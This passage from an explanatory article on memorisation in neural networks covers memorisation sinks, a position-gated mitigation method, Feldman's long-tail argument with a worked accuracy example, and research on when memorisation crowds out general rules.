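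1. Give each passage an identification number that is the same for every copy.
2. In each two-layer block, keep 70% of the neurons switched on for all text. The other 30% are sinks.
3. For each passage, use its number to choose a fixed 30% of the sinks and switch off the rest.
4. Train all the active neurons as usual.
5. After training, remove all the sinks.

A block in the small model has 4,096 neurons, so about 2,870 are shared and 1,230 are sinks, of which about 370 are active for any one passage. Between two appearances of a passage, every other text changes the shared neurons and tends to erase the details stored there. Most other texts don't change any given sink, so the details last longer in the sinks. When the passage returns, its sinks already predict it well, which leaves little gradient to store it in the shared neurons again. The shared neurons retain what the passage has in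 common with other texts, because those texts keep reinforcing it.

With ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. After the researchers removed the sinks, it was about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised the stories, so some memorisation remained. The loss on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training, and lower than when the researchers left the repeated stories out of training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories.

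Memorisation sinks depend on identifying copies of the same text. They still worked when 10% of repeats had the wrong identifying number, but much less well at 50%. The experiments measured loss rather than recitation or factual knowledge. A fact that appears only in one repeated document could be stored in the sinks and lost when they are removed. The method builds on example-tied dropout, which prevented Sakarvadia and colleagues' models from learning properly. The two teams used different models and data, so it is unclear why memorisation sinks did better.

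A newer approach leaves most tokens unchanged. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) adds a gate to Pythia-2.8B that triggers only at certain positions in the text. The share of memorised passages that the model reproduced fell by 49 percentage points, and the gate altered 3.3% of correct tokens.

### Why some examples have to be memorised

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* argues that a learner often needs memorisation to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data, whereas these methods are all designed to remove it. Real datasets often have a long tail, meaning many rare types of example that together make up a substantial share of the data. When a type appears only once in training, there is no shared pattern to learn, so the learner can only get later examples of that type right by fitting the one it saw.

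Suppose that 80% of photographs show common types of object, which a network classifies perfectly. The other 20% are spread over 2,000 rare types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The type does not reveal its class until the network has seen a labelled example, so a guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time. In a training set of 10,000 photographs, these are the expected numbers of rare types:

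| Appearances in training | Rare types | Share of new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 736 | 7.4% |
| One | 736 | 7.4% |
| Two or more | 528 | 5.3% |

A network that fits the single examples classifies 93.4% of new photographs correctly, assuming one example is enough for it to recognise a type. A network that doesn't fit them classifies only 86.8% correctly, because it has to guess on another 7.4% of photographs.

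The benefit depends on how rare the types are. If the same 20% were spread over 200,000 types, each with a frequency of one in a million, the training set would contain about 1,980 single examples. Fitting them would raise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because new photographs would almost never match them. The learner can't pick out the useful single examples in advance because, as *SoK* points out, a mislabelled example looks just like a useful rare one. Fitting both is worthwhile if errors are few and each affects only very similar inputs, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

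Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Computing the memorisation score exactly would require retraining without each example in turn, as *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) notes, so they estimated it from many networks trained on random subsets of the data. They used the same networks to measure how much each training image helped with each test image. Removing highly memorised images reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, and classifying some test images correctly depended heavily on a single memorised image that closely resembled them. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reported the first such test on language tasks, with similar results. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine rare things it has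 memorised to handle new cases.

### When memorisation crowds out rules

The opposing claim is that too much memorisation stops a network from finding general rules. The best evidence comes from the cow and camel pictures and from Yang and colleagues' copying task. In the copying task, networks that had memorised the exceptions had almost no gradient left to move them towards the rule.

The amount a network stores may matter less than what else it learns. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained models repeatedly on text from an artificial random process, and their loss on new text rose as they memorised. Replacing some tokens with random ones sometimes lowered that loss, even though the models fitted their training text at least as closely as before. In Ghosal and colleagues' ordinary training runs, loss fell on both the repeated stories and new ones.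 Huang and colleagues found that larger models, which retained individual examples for longer, were better at learning rare rules.

The two sides mostly study different kinds of example. In the experiments where memorising kept networks from learning a rule, the rule would have covered the memorised examples. Feldman's argument concerns examples for which the rest of the data offers no such rule. Birthdays are an extreme case, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help to predict anyone else's. If regularisation removes the memorised answer to a sum, the network can still compute it, but if it removes a birthday, the network has only about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date.

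A model can store a birthday in about 8.5 bits without being able to recite the page it came from. A model trained with goldfish loss is most likely to miss facts that the training text words in only one way. If a sentence gives someone's birth year as a single token and k = 4, there is a one in four chance that training leaves that token out of the loss, however often the sentence is repeated. If three differently worded sentences give the year, the chance that it is left out of all three is 1 in 64.
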